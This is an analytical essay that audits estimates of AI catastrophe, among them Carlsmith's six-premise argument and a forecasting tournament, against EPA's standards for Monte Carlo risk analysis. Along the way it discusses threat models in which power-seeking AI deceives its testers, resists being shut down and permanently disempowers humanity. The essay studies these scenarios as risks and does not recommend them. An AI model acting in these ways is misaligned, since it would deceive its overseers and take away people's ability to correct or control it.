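# Auditing published estimates of AI catastrophe against EPA's standards for Monte Carlo risk analysis

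## What EPA requires of a probabilistic risk assessment

A probabilistic risk assessment estimates the likelihood or size of a harm as a range of values, with a probability for each part of the range. Regulators use such assessments for pesticides, drinking water and contaminated rivers. In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed eight conditions that an assessment should meet before the agency accepts it for review. Philosophers and forecasters have since published estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. These include a six-premise argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, a simulation built on that argument, and the results of a forecasting tournament on threats to human survival. Nobody wrote these estimates for a regulator, but readers can check each of them against EPA's conditions.

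### How a Monte Carlo analysis works

EPA mainly had Monte Carlo analysis in mind. *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (EPA, 1997) defines it as a computer-based method, dating from the 1940s, that uses statistical sampling to approximate the solution of an equation or model. The analyst writes an equation and gives each input a distribution (a list of possible values and how probable each one is) instead of a single number. A computer then draws a random value from each distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results.

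If a town's tap water contains 10 micrograms of a contaminant per litre, a resident's daily dose, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight, is 10 times the litres drunk, divided by the resident's weight in kilograms. In this example, residents drink from 0.5 to 2.5 litres a day and weigh from 50 to 100 kilograms, with every value in each range equally likely. Real surveys would give less regular distributions, but these make the arithmetic easy to check.

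Someone with average intake and average weight gets 10 × 1.5 ÷ 75, or 0.20 micrograms per kilogram. The lightest person drinking the most gets 10 × 2.5 ÷ 50, or 0.50. Unlike these two calculations, a Monte Carlo simulation lets a regulator estimate how many people come near the worst case. In this example, the mean dose is about 0.21, and one resident in twenty takes in more than 0.38.

The spread in that result comes entirely from variability, meaning real differences between members of a population. Further study can describe these differences better but cannot reduce them, since people will still have different weights. Uncertainty is lack of knowledge about a quantity, a model or a scenario, and further study may reduce it. If the town has tested its water only once, and the true concentration could be anywhere from 5 to 20 micrograms per litre, the dose that one resident in twenty exceeds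 could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.75. More tests would narrow that range.

EPA's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Case Studies* (2014) explains that a distribution for variability represents how often something occurs, while a distribution for uncertainty represents a degree of belief. If an analyst mixes the two, readers cannot tell whether "5 percent" means that one person in twenty is affected or that there is a 5 percent chance that everyone is. One remedy is a two-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis, in which an outer loop draws values for uncertain quantities (the concentration) and an inner loop draws values for quantities that vary between people (intake and weight).

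### Why EPA set conditions

Before the 1990s, EPA usually assessed risk deterministically. The assessor entered a single value for each variable in the equation and calculated a single risk. Some values were typical and others deliberately cautious, so the result lay, as EPA later conceded, "at some unknown point in the range of possible risks". Critics took this as proof that the agency exaggerated risks. Since the 1980s, expert bodies including the National Research Council had been telling EPA to describe its uncertainty openly.

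Interest in Monte Carlo analysis grew faster than EPA's guidance on it. EPA held a workshop of specialists in May 1996, and a technical panel turned its conclusions into sixteen guiding principles, published in March 1997. EPA's *Policy for Use of Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessment* (1997) followed on May 15. In the memo he circulated with it, *Use of Probabilistic Techniques (Including Monte Carlo Analysis) in Risk Assessment*, deputy administrator Hansen (1997) admitted that a clear agency position "has been lacking". He described the policy's conditions as a baseline that an analysis has to meet before EPA will accept it for further review. In return, staff may not reject an assessment merely because it uses Monte Carlo or a similar technique.

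### The eight conditions

In plain words, and with the water example where it helps, the conditions are these.

1. Define the question. The assessment has to state its purpose and scope, the questions it tries to answer, and its endpoint, which is the precisely defined outcome whose size or probability it estimates. It also has to discuss any especially exposed or susceptible groups that it evaluated, such as children.

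2. Document the work well enough for an outsider to reproduce the result. This takes in the models, the data, the software and every assumption that matters much to the answer, along with a discussion of how well the data represent the population under study. The principles add that the analyst should show all the formulas and define all the terms.

3. Present a sensitivity analysis, a test of how much the result changes when inputs, assumptions or model structure change. EPA wants a first round early on, so that the analyst knows which inputs deserve a full distribution. It also wants alternative models tried, because a different equation can move the answer more than different numbers in the same equation.

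4. Deal with dependence, a link between inputs such that if one is higher than expected another probably is too. The run described above drew intake and weight independently. Suppose instead that heavier people drink more, so strictly that ranking the town by weight and ranking it by intake give the same order. The mean dose hardly moves, from 0.21 to 0.19. The dose that one resident in twenty exceeds falls from 0.38 to 0.25.

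5. Show the distribution of every input and output in tables and graphs, with the mean, the median and other figures of interest marked, and justify the choice of each. The analyst should separate variability from uncertainty where possible.

6. Show that the middle and the upper tail of the result are numerically stable, meaning that they stop shifting as the number of draws grows. With 100 draws, the 95th percentile in the water example will usually land somewhere between 0.33 and 0.42, and with 1,000 draws between 0.36 and 0.39. EPA advises running more simulations than seem necessary, repeating them with separate sets of random numbers, and recording the seeds that generated them.

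7. Report point estimates as well, if possible. A point estimate is a single number with no distribution around it, like the 0.20 and 0.50 worked out by hand above. Setting these beside the simulated results lets a reader compare the new analysis with older ones. According to the principles, a large gap between the two usually means that somebody changed the data or the method, and the analyst should then say what changed.

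8. Match the exposure estimate to the toxicity measure. Toxicologists build assumptions into their figures, for instance that an adult of a standard weight drinks the water for a lifetime. A simulated dose for people who lived in the town for five years does not fit such a figure until somebody converts it.

The conditions condense the sixteen principles, and EPA cites the relevant principles after most conditions. It cites four for documentation and six for the treatment of distributions, but none for the first and last conditions. No condition corresponds to the principle that results should be presented at several levels of detail for different audiences. Another principle limits what any reviewer can demand, because EPA accepts that nobody can characterize every uncertainty and asks the analyst to disclose which ones the analysis represents and which it leaves out.

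Some conditions are less strict than others. EPA asks analysts to keep variability and uncertainty apart "where possible" (condition 5) and to give point estimates "if possible" (condition 7). An analyst who cannot do one of these, and explains why, has not broken that condition.

### What the policy covers and how far it binds

EPA states that the policy creates no legal rights or obligations and is not a binding norm. The agency keeps discretion over how to assess a risk in a particular case, and nobody may cite departures from the policy to delay an agency decision. Hansen's memo is worded more firmly, with its conditions "to be met" before review. The two texts are compatible if one reads the conditions as instructions that tell EPA staff what to expect from an analysis but that nobody outside the agency can enforce.

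The policy does not recommend Monte Carlo analysis for every problem. EPA describes a tiered approach, in which the assessor starts with a simple calculation and moves to a more complex one only if the decision calls for it. If a screening estimate known to overstate the risk is still well below the level of concern, the assessor can stop.

Before listing its eight conditions, EPA adds a further proviso that probabilistic techniques are viable "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions". The policy does not define "adequate", and the principles are more permissive than the phrase suggests. They allow surrogate data (figures from another place or population) if the analyst can justify them, and expert judgment if the analyst is explicit about it. They also define probability both as a long-run frequency and as a person's degree of belief given what that person knows, with the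 appropriate definition depending on the available data. EPA notes that complete and directly representative data are rare in exposure work, so inference is "inherently subjective".

An assessment of a toxic chemical has to establish exposure, which is how much of the substance people take in, and dose-response, which is what a given amount does to them. In 1997 nearly all the experience with Monte Carlo methods in human health was with exposure, so EPA said that the policy, the conditions and the principles were not intended to apply to human dose-response evaluations "until this application of probabilistic analysis has been studied further". The policy did cover dose-response from the start in ecological assessments, which concern fish, birds and other wildlife.

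The exclusion meant that EPA's standard did not apply to such work, but the work was still allowed. The 2014 paper says the policy "does not rule out" probabilistic analyses of health effects, and it includes one as a case study. EPA's research and air offices had used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgments from specialists, to describe the uncertainty about how many deaths a reduction in fine particle pollution would prevent, which is a human dose-response question. But the paper acknowledges that experience with probabilistic methods for dose-response was still not extensive seventeen years after the policy.

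### The policy's standing in 2026

EPA's web page for the policy, last updated on August 1, 2025, still offered the 1997 text for download in May 2026. The page also links to the 2014 white paper, which supplements the policy but does not replace it. The white paper states that it prescribes no specific approach. It mainly adds sixteen case studies from EPA's own offices, eleven on human health and five on ecology, sorted into three groups by complexity. The most advanced group includes two-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis and three expert elicitations, one on sea-level rise from climate change. The paper also takes up a National Research Council recommendation that assessors decide how much uncertainty analysis to do at the planning stage, when they define the problem.

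Two newer instruments apply to federal agencies generally. The White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, Executive Order 14303 of May 23, 2025, lists nine criteria for good science, including that it be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, and "structured for falsifiability of hypotheses". The order requires agency employees to document how uncertainty propagates through any model they use. It also requires agencies to publish, as far as practicable, the data and source code behind scientific information that will clearly affect important policies. Much of this repeats EPA's second and fifth conditions with more authority.

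Under a clause of the order that has no counterpart in the 1997 policy, agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent to the agency's action. The order's examples of misuse are a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale and a climate scenario with implausibly high coal use. An agency that wanted to act on an estimate of AI catastrophe would find this clause awkward to apply, because the estimate is supposed to settle whether the scenario is highly unlikely. The word "pertinent" gives agencies considerable discretion, however, and in national security work the order applies only as far as the agency's head decides.

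The second instrument is Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) instructions for weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. The version in force is the text of September 17, 2003. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order issued that January, directed OMB to reinstate that text and revoke the November 2023 revision. OMB did so on February 12, 2025, and the White House list of OMB memoranda shows no later change to the circular through June 2026. Cordes (2026), one of eight invited peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, considers the circular a durable framework but thinks research had advanced enough by 2023 to justify a substantial update.

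OMB's 2003 Circular A-4 covers economically significant rules. When the circular was introduced, Graham told agency heads in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis* that these are generally rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. Resources for the Future's *Not a Sure Thing* reports that the circular requires an uncertainty analysis once annual costs or benefits exceed $1 billion, and predicts that EPA will use such analyses more in response. Any federal rule meant to prevent an AI catastrophe could easily pass the $1 billion threshold.

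### Borrowing the standard for AI

No EPA rule covers AI. OMB's recent AI memoranda address how agencies use and buy AI systems, not how to estimate the chance that those systems will cause a disaster. This audit therefore applies the 1997 conditions to published estimates whose authors never agreed to meet them.

There are decent grounds for applying EPA's policy to estimates of AI catastrophe. Most of its conditions are not specific to chemistry, since an outsider assessing any estimate needs to know what question it answers, which inputs affect it most and whether those inputs are correlated. EPA wrote that the spirit of the policy and its conditions apply equally to methods other than Monte Carlo, so an estimate made by multiplying a few probabilities is not exempt. The agency also accepted degrees of belief as probabilities, so a number for an unprecedented event can count as a probability.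 The conditions are also older than every estimate under review, so nobody can have drafted them to favour a high or low figure.

One objection to applying these conditions to AI is that EPA wrote them for populations that a surveyor can sample. Conditions 1 and 8 mention susceptible subgroups and toxicity measures, which a reviewer has to reinterpret before applying them to AI. In a discussion of climate tipping points, Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes the broader difficulty that regulatory analysis suits harms whose probability an analyst can quantify "with reasonable confidence" and is harder to apply to other harms. The article also calls OMB's guidance on uncertain catastrophes vague, and that guidance, which dates from 2003, is once again the current text.

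The dose-response exclusion is also a reason not to claim that an AI estimate would have passed at EPA. People disagree less about how widely the world will use powerful AI systems than about what those systems will do to it, and the second question loosely resembles the half of the problem that EPA excluded in 1997. The agency might therefore have had no standard to apply to the most contested step of an AI estimate.

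These objections apply much more strongly to some conditions than to others. Authors can define their endpoint, publish their model and test its sensitivity however unusual the subject is, so applying EPA's standard to those conditions seems entirely fair. Where a condition presupposes measurements, a plain "fail" would not distinguish authors who left out something they could have supplied from authors who faced a requirement nobody could meet. The audit therefore uses three verdicts.

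This audit counts a condition as met if the published material satisfies it. It assesses the analysis, so a well-documented estimate can still be badly wrong.

A repairable failure is a condition that the published estimate does not meet but could meet with more disclosure or analysis. A water study has a repairable failure if it omits its graphs, its random seeds, or any analysis of whether heavier people drink more.

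An estimate fails a condition in principle when no disclosure or analysis could meet that condition, because the data it requires cannot exist before the event. This should seldom happen with water studies, since researchers can nearly always measure more people's body weight or test the well again. Such a failure is not the authors' fault, but it does limit how far readers can rely on their estimate.

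Several conditions contain more than one requirement, so different parts of a single condition can receive different verdicts. The third verdict should be used with restraint, because "the data do not exist" is an easy excuse. For example, under EPA's fourteenth principle, an analyst who suspects that two inputs are linked but lacks the data to measure the link should try a range of assumed links and report how much the result changes. Missing data on dependence is therefore a repairable failure in an AI estimate, just as it is in a water study.

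## The estimates chosen for the audit

To reach any of these verdicts, a reviewer needs a stated question (which outcome, by what date), a stated method for getting from evidence to a figure, and inputs that other people can inspect and dispute. Most publicly stated probabilities of AI catastrophe come with some kind of question but little information about the method or inputs.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading developers of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post, in which he wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

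Hubinger states the outcome and the period clearly enough, but he gives no method for his 10 percent estimate, so there is nothing to audit. He did give a reason for worry, which Fortune (2026) also reported, that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. Readers cannot work out how much his estimate depends on that, or how much it would fall if Anthropic announced a plan. It would be unfair to fault him for leaving out the method, since he gave the estimate in a social media post.

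Such figures, nicknamed p(doom), circulate anyway, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described legislators and investors suddenly taking an interest in them. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, without specifying a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Averaging these with Hubinger's figure would make no sense, because the three men were answering different questions.

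In a survey, at least, all respondents answer the same question. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these researchers with the audience at an event at Harvard, whose mean answer to almost the same question was 50.5 percent before the event began. The audience had chosen to come, which probably explains part of the gap. Neither group's averages show what respondents assumed about how the disaster would happen.

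The audit focuses on two estimates that come with considerable supporting detail. Carlsmith published each step of his reasoning with its probability. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament published precise definitions, forecasts for three dates, and summaries of the participants' arguments.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines the risk that by 2070 people will lose control of AI systems that seek power, and that humanity will never regain the power it loses to them. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He picked 2070 because many of his readers, or their children, could expect to be alive then.

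The argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the game.

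Carlsmith gives each premise a probability and a few words of explanation.

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems: 65 percent. This comes from his own forecast of AI progress, informed by other research at Open Philanthropy. He spends little time defending it and invites readers with different forecasts to put in their own.

2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80 percent. He uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, then there is an incentive to make flammable tables. The other 20 percent mostly covers the possibility that specialized systems, without planning or strategic awareness, turn out to be good enough for nearly everything.

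3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40 percent. What counts is how a system would behave in the situations it actually meets, which is a lower bar than good behaviour in every conceivable situation. Carlsmith thinks the higher bar would be very hard to reach. About the lower one he is unsure, partly because he expects ordinary testing to expose many faulty systems before anyone deploys them, unless the systems successfully deceive their testers.

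4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in misaligned ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars: 65 percent. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than the cost of Chernobyl. Against this premise he counts the smaller accidents that would probably come first and serve as warnings, and the strong incentives everybody would have to avoid mistakes on such a scale.

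5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40 percent. A trillion dollars of damage is still very far from the loss of all human control, and the world might correct itself in between. He adds that if things had already gone that wrong, he would not be optimistic.

6. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe: 95 percent. Carlsmith borrows this term from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Humans need not die out. The remaining 5 percent leaves room for the possibility that the AI systems in charge would create a good future, and Carlsmith admits he has not thought about this premise very much.

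Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or 5.1 percent, which Carlsmith rounds to 5 percent. The running product after each premise is 65, 52, 20.8, 13.5, 5.4 and 5.1 percent.

Every figure after the first is conditional, meaning that Carlsmith chooses it assuming all the earlier premises are true. The figures must be conditional to be multiplied, because the probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Using the unconditional probability of the second would be correct only if it didn't depend on the first, and here it depends heavily, since nobody can deploy a system that nobody can build.

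Without assuming the earlier premises, the fourth premise therefore has a probability of about 13.5 percent on Carlsmith's numbers, if one ignores the unusual cases where it comes true although the second or third is false. On the same simplification, the stand-alone probabilities of the six premises are the six running totals above. An analyst who mistakenly multiplied them would get less than 0.003 percent, having included the doubt about whether anyone can build APS systems in all six factors.

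The figures also depend on which premises they are conditioned on. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument in three premises, omitting the one about incentives. He lowers the probability that alignment is the harder path from 40 to 35 percent because, without strong incentives, fewer faulty systems would look attractive to deploy. Given his 80 percent probability of strong incentives, the two figures imply a probability of about 15 percent when such incentives are absent (0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35). Readers can work out this unstated judgment because he published his inputs.

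Carlsmith treats 5 percent as a lower bound for his question, since AI systems could take power without all six premises holding. For example, somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out disasters in which AI helps the wrong people gain power, and asks readers to hold all his numbers "very lightly".

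In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10 percent, but he gave no new probabilities for the premises. Raising the first premise to certainty would bring the product only to 7.9 percent, or 9.9 with the extra two points, so faster AI progress cannot explain the whole increase. Without the revised inputs, the newer figure is about as hard to check as Hubinger's. The audit therefore covers the 2021 version, along with a later simulation by Bates that replaces Carlsmith's six point estimates with distributions.

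### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran this tournament from June to October 2022. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports 169 participants and 172 questions. Some participants were superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier short-range forecasting tournaments. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

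The numbers of superforecasters and experts are less clear. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the tables in the same article include answers from 88 superforecasters. The article may have swapped the two totals, which would explain the contradiction.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and specialists in separate online groups, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Next, they merged each superforecaster group with a specialist group for a second round of debate. Participants submitted individual forecasts again after debating, so no team had to agree on a number. In the last stage, they revised their forecasts, and forecasting closed on October 31.

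The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those whose predictions came closest earned the best scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonus payments for participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted their colleagues' forecasts well.

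Reciprocal scoring measures how well forecasters predict their colleagues' estimates, which may or may not indicate how well they predict the future. High scorers tended to give lower estimates of risk, but Hadshar points out that superforecasters outscored specialists only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' estimates. The two groups predicted the specialists' estimates about equally well.

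The tournament asked about two outcomes caused by AI. Extinction meant that AI wipes out humanity or reduces it to fewer than 5,000 people. Catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of humans die within five years. Hadshar reports these medians:

| Outcome and group | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI specialists | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
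| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI specialists | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The specialists' median for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, it is 200 times the superforecasters', though both 2030 figures are tiny. The specialists' medians also come from far fewer people, since most of the experts worked on something other than AI.

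These numbers are easy to confuse with the same tournament's estimates of extinction from all causes by 2100, for which the median expert gave 6 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. The 6 percent is double the specialists' figure for AI risk.

The organisers had hoped that argument would bring the two sides closer, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly moved either side. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as ideal reasoners would. They suggest it is less puzzling if participants were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, on questions where they were unlikely to face an embarrassing result soon.

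### How the two estimates differ in kind

Carlsmith's estimate is a small model with six inputs and an equation, so anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and calculate a new result. Each tournament forecast is a direct judgment about the final outcome. Participants could reach their forecasts however they liked, and the organisers took the median forecast.

The difference matters because people can agree on a total for opposite reasons, and the median doesn't show those reasons. One forecaster might think that very powerful AI is 90 percent likely this century but has only a 1.1 percent chance of killing everyone if it arrives. Another might think such AI is only 5 percent likely but would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. Both would enter 1 percent in the tournament. If it then became certain that powerful AI was coming, the first forecaster's estimate would rise only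 to 1.1 percent, while the second's would rise to 20 percent.

The written explanations help a little. The teams summarized the arguments their members had used, and Hadshar collects them by topic. Sceptics argued, for example, that many people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Others replied that AI systems might act first to prevent humans from shutting them down. But the teams' summaries don't give probabilities for these arguments, so a reader cannot tell how much each one contributed to anybody's forecast.

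A survey after the tournament came closer to separating the steps. It asked how likely human extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply do all human work or has comparably large effects, arrived by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who responded, the median rose from 0.225 percent for AI extinction without that assumption to 1 percent with it. Among AI specialists, it rose from 2 to 6 percent, based on just over 20 answers. Some of the superforecasters' low figure seems to reflect doubt that AGI would arrive in time, rather than confidence that it would be harmless. The results cannot be turned into a two-step version of Carlsmith's model, because the two questions defined extinction slightly differently and group medians need not multiply together as one person's probabilities do.

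EPA's guidance allows both kinds of estimate, but they give a reviewer different evidence. A reviewer can inspect Carlsmith's steps, but all the probabilities are his own, and he notes that most of the people he talks to about the subject are already worried about it. The tournament drew on many people with different views, but most of their intermediate steps remain unknown.

### Newer estimates

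Both sets of numbers are old for such a fast-moving subject. Carlsmith chose his in April 2021. The tournament's participants finished forecasting in October 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute later found that they had underestimated AI progress. None of the several newer estimates supersedes these two.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) resembles Carlsmith's argument in breaking the risk into factors and combining them in an equation, but its inputs are "rough numerical guesses vaguely linked to the experts' narratives", chosen to be consistent with totals that people had already announced. In one scenario, with factors of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the equation gives 0.38 percent, which is exactly the tournament superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100. Treating this result as independent support for the tournament would count the same forecast twice. The paper also reports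 that, as of March 2026, the mean forecast on Metaculus, an online prediction platform, was 5 percent for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. That figure does not separate AI from other causes.

In a follow-up to the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The organisers selected participants because they disagreed, so the figures are useful for studying why the two groups differ but are poor evidence of what experts in general believe.

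Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question from the survey of AI researchers. Each model gave a probability, a 90 percent interval and a short explanation, which is more than most humans provide. But language models learn from text in which people have already argued about estimates of this risk, so their answers are hard to treat as separate evidence.

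The closest thing to a successor to the tournament is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the survey wave of May 19 to June 10, 2026, which used the tournament's threshold for catastrophe, the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and a 10 percent chance if progress is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical work.

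An expert who considered those two scenarios equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would arrive at 6 percent overall. Any other weighting gives a result between 2 and 10 percent, below the 12 percent that the tournament's AI specialists gave in 2022. This difference does not establish that experts have become less worried, because the two panels had different members and, again, group medians don't necessarily combine this way.

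In the same wave, the median expert gave a much higher probability, 62 percent, to a much smaller disaster: AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. This estimate cannot substitute for Carlsmith's fourth premise, because it covers cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure even when no AI system was seeking power.

The institute's summary of the 2026 wave gives no probability of extinction and no unconditional probability of AI catastrophe. The tournament remains the institute's best-documented source for both. The institute could easily produce a direct replacement by putting the 2022 extinction question to the panel, which already revisits old questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the previous wave, in which members updated forecasts from 2025 about AI's effect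 on society by 2040.

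## Whether the question is defined and the answers are comparable

EPA calls a clear and unambiguous statement of purpose and scope the "critical first step" in an exposure assessment. Public discussion of AI risk usually skips this step. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who quote a p(doom) mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Elon Musk has put his figure at around 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome, but we can't tell from those numbers whether they disagree.

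The audited estimates are much more explicit. Condition 1 requires a well-defined endpoint. Conditions 7 and 8 matter when people use the answer by comparing it with other estimates or multiplying it by a loss.

### The endpoints side by side

| Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from AI systems that seek power in unintended ways | 2070 | None |
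| Tournament, extinction | AI wipes out humanity or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | None |
| Tournament, catastrophe | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | None |
| Bates | Out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity | None | Somebody builds advanced AI |

Suppose that in 2065, AI systems that nobody can switch off run the world's economy and armies, while people live comfortably but have no say in anything important. If that situation is permanent, it probably falls under Carlsmith's and Bates's endpoints, but it falls under neither of the tournament's endpoints because nobody has died.

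Suppose that terrorists use an obedient AI system to design a pathogen that kills a billion people in a year. This would probably count as a catastrophe in the tournament, where teams discussed engineered pathogens and reckless military use of AI. Carlsmith's estimate excludes it because the AI system was not seeking power. The time periods also differ. If a rogue AI system killed everyone in 2085, the tournament's forecast for 2100 would cover the event, but Carlsmith's estimate would not, because it ends in 2070.

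Neither the tournament's estimate of extinction nor Carlsmith's estimate of existential catastrophe sets an upper or lower limit on the other. The tournament's estimate covers more causes and thirty more years, but Carlsmith's includes outcomes with billions of survivors. Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so it would have to be less likely if both estimates covered the same causes and the same years.

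In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says the organisers split existential catastrophe into extinction risk and catastrophic risk. Both are easy to count, but permanent disempowerment without mass death fits into neither. Such disempowerment could account for a large part of Carlsmith's 5 percent, though he doesn't say how much.

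The same forecasters give quite different probabilities for different endpoints. The superforecasters' median for 2100 is 5.6 times as high for catastrophe as for extinction, and the AI specialists' median is four times as high. One reason is that extinction depends on the people who are hardest to reach. Hadshar quotes a team that pointed to two million inhabitants of the Sahara and about ten thousand people in uncontacted tribes. The tribes alone have twice as many people as the tournament's threshold for extinction. This is a decent argument that extinction is unlikely, but it hardly affects Carlsmith's estimate, since AI systems could take control of the world without reaching either group.

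### Terms that two readers could apply differently

Carlsmith says he has not formulated his premises precisely enough for prediction markets, where people bet on a question and someone later has to decide who won. Several of his terms would make that decision difficult.

An APS system has to outperform the best humans at "some set of tasks" that confer significant power in today's world. One reader might accept a system that excels at hacking and scientific research, while another might also require it to be more persuasive than any politician. The first reader should give premise 1 a higher probability and premise 5 a lower one, because weaker systems are less likely to disempower everybody. Carlsmith admits that the standard is imprecise and that he has erred towards including weaker systems. He also notes that the tasks that confer power can change as technology and society do.

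The $1 trillion damage threshold applies to all the power-seeking systems together and has no time limit, so it is less exact than it looks. If such systems stole $50 billion a year for twenty years, they would reach it without any single event that people would call a disaster. A reader who pictures one enormous crisis will give premise 4 a lower probability than a reader who adds up the thefts.

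Disempowerment is even harder to verify. A judge in 2070 could not confirm that it was permanent, because people might regain control in 2090. Carlsmith points out that AI systems could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. Two observers of that economy might disagree about whether humans had lost control or merely bought what they wanted.

Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilization could realistically reach, and he invites readers to substitute their own definition. He explains in a footnote why he didn't use a more precise one. If humanity's potential means the best future still open to it, a permanent dictatorship might not reduce that potential, since the dictators could always choose to step down. If potential means the probability-weighted average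 value of the future, then learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith argues that one person working through the argument can keep the same meanings in mind throughout. He also thinks that the overall probability of permanent disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous than the separate premises. This seems right for his own estimate, and it makes the product of his probabilities a coherent statement of what he believes. But it doesn't help once a second person supplies numbers. Bates, who reused the six-premise structure, describes Carlsmith's model as not distinguishing out-of-control AI from the misuse of AI by people. Carlsmith does exclude misuse, but he says so explicitly only in a footnote near the end. EPA wants the scope in a "problem formulation" section, where Bates would have been more likely to see it.

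The tournament meets condition 1. A census could settle how many people were alive, although investigators might still argue over whether AI had caused the deaths, for instance after a nuclear war that began with a faulty automated warning. Carlsmith meets the condition's requirement about purpose, since he says what kind of danger he is examining and why he chose 2070. His endpoint is a repairable failure because its notion of disempowerment is vague. Bates's endpoint is also a repairable failure, because it uses the same notion and because some of the people Bates surveyed understood "alignment" differently from others.

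Carlsmith has already written part of the repair. In a footnote he gives a more precise threshold for advanced AI that he prefers, namely that unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Disempowerment could have a wording such as this:

> By the end of 2070, AI systems acting against the intentions of their developers and operators control most of the world's computing, electricity and weapons, and no human institution overrules them or shuts them down during the following ten years.

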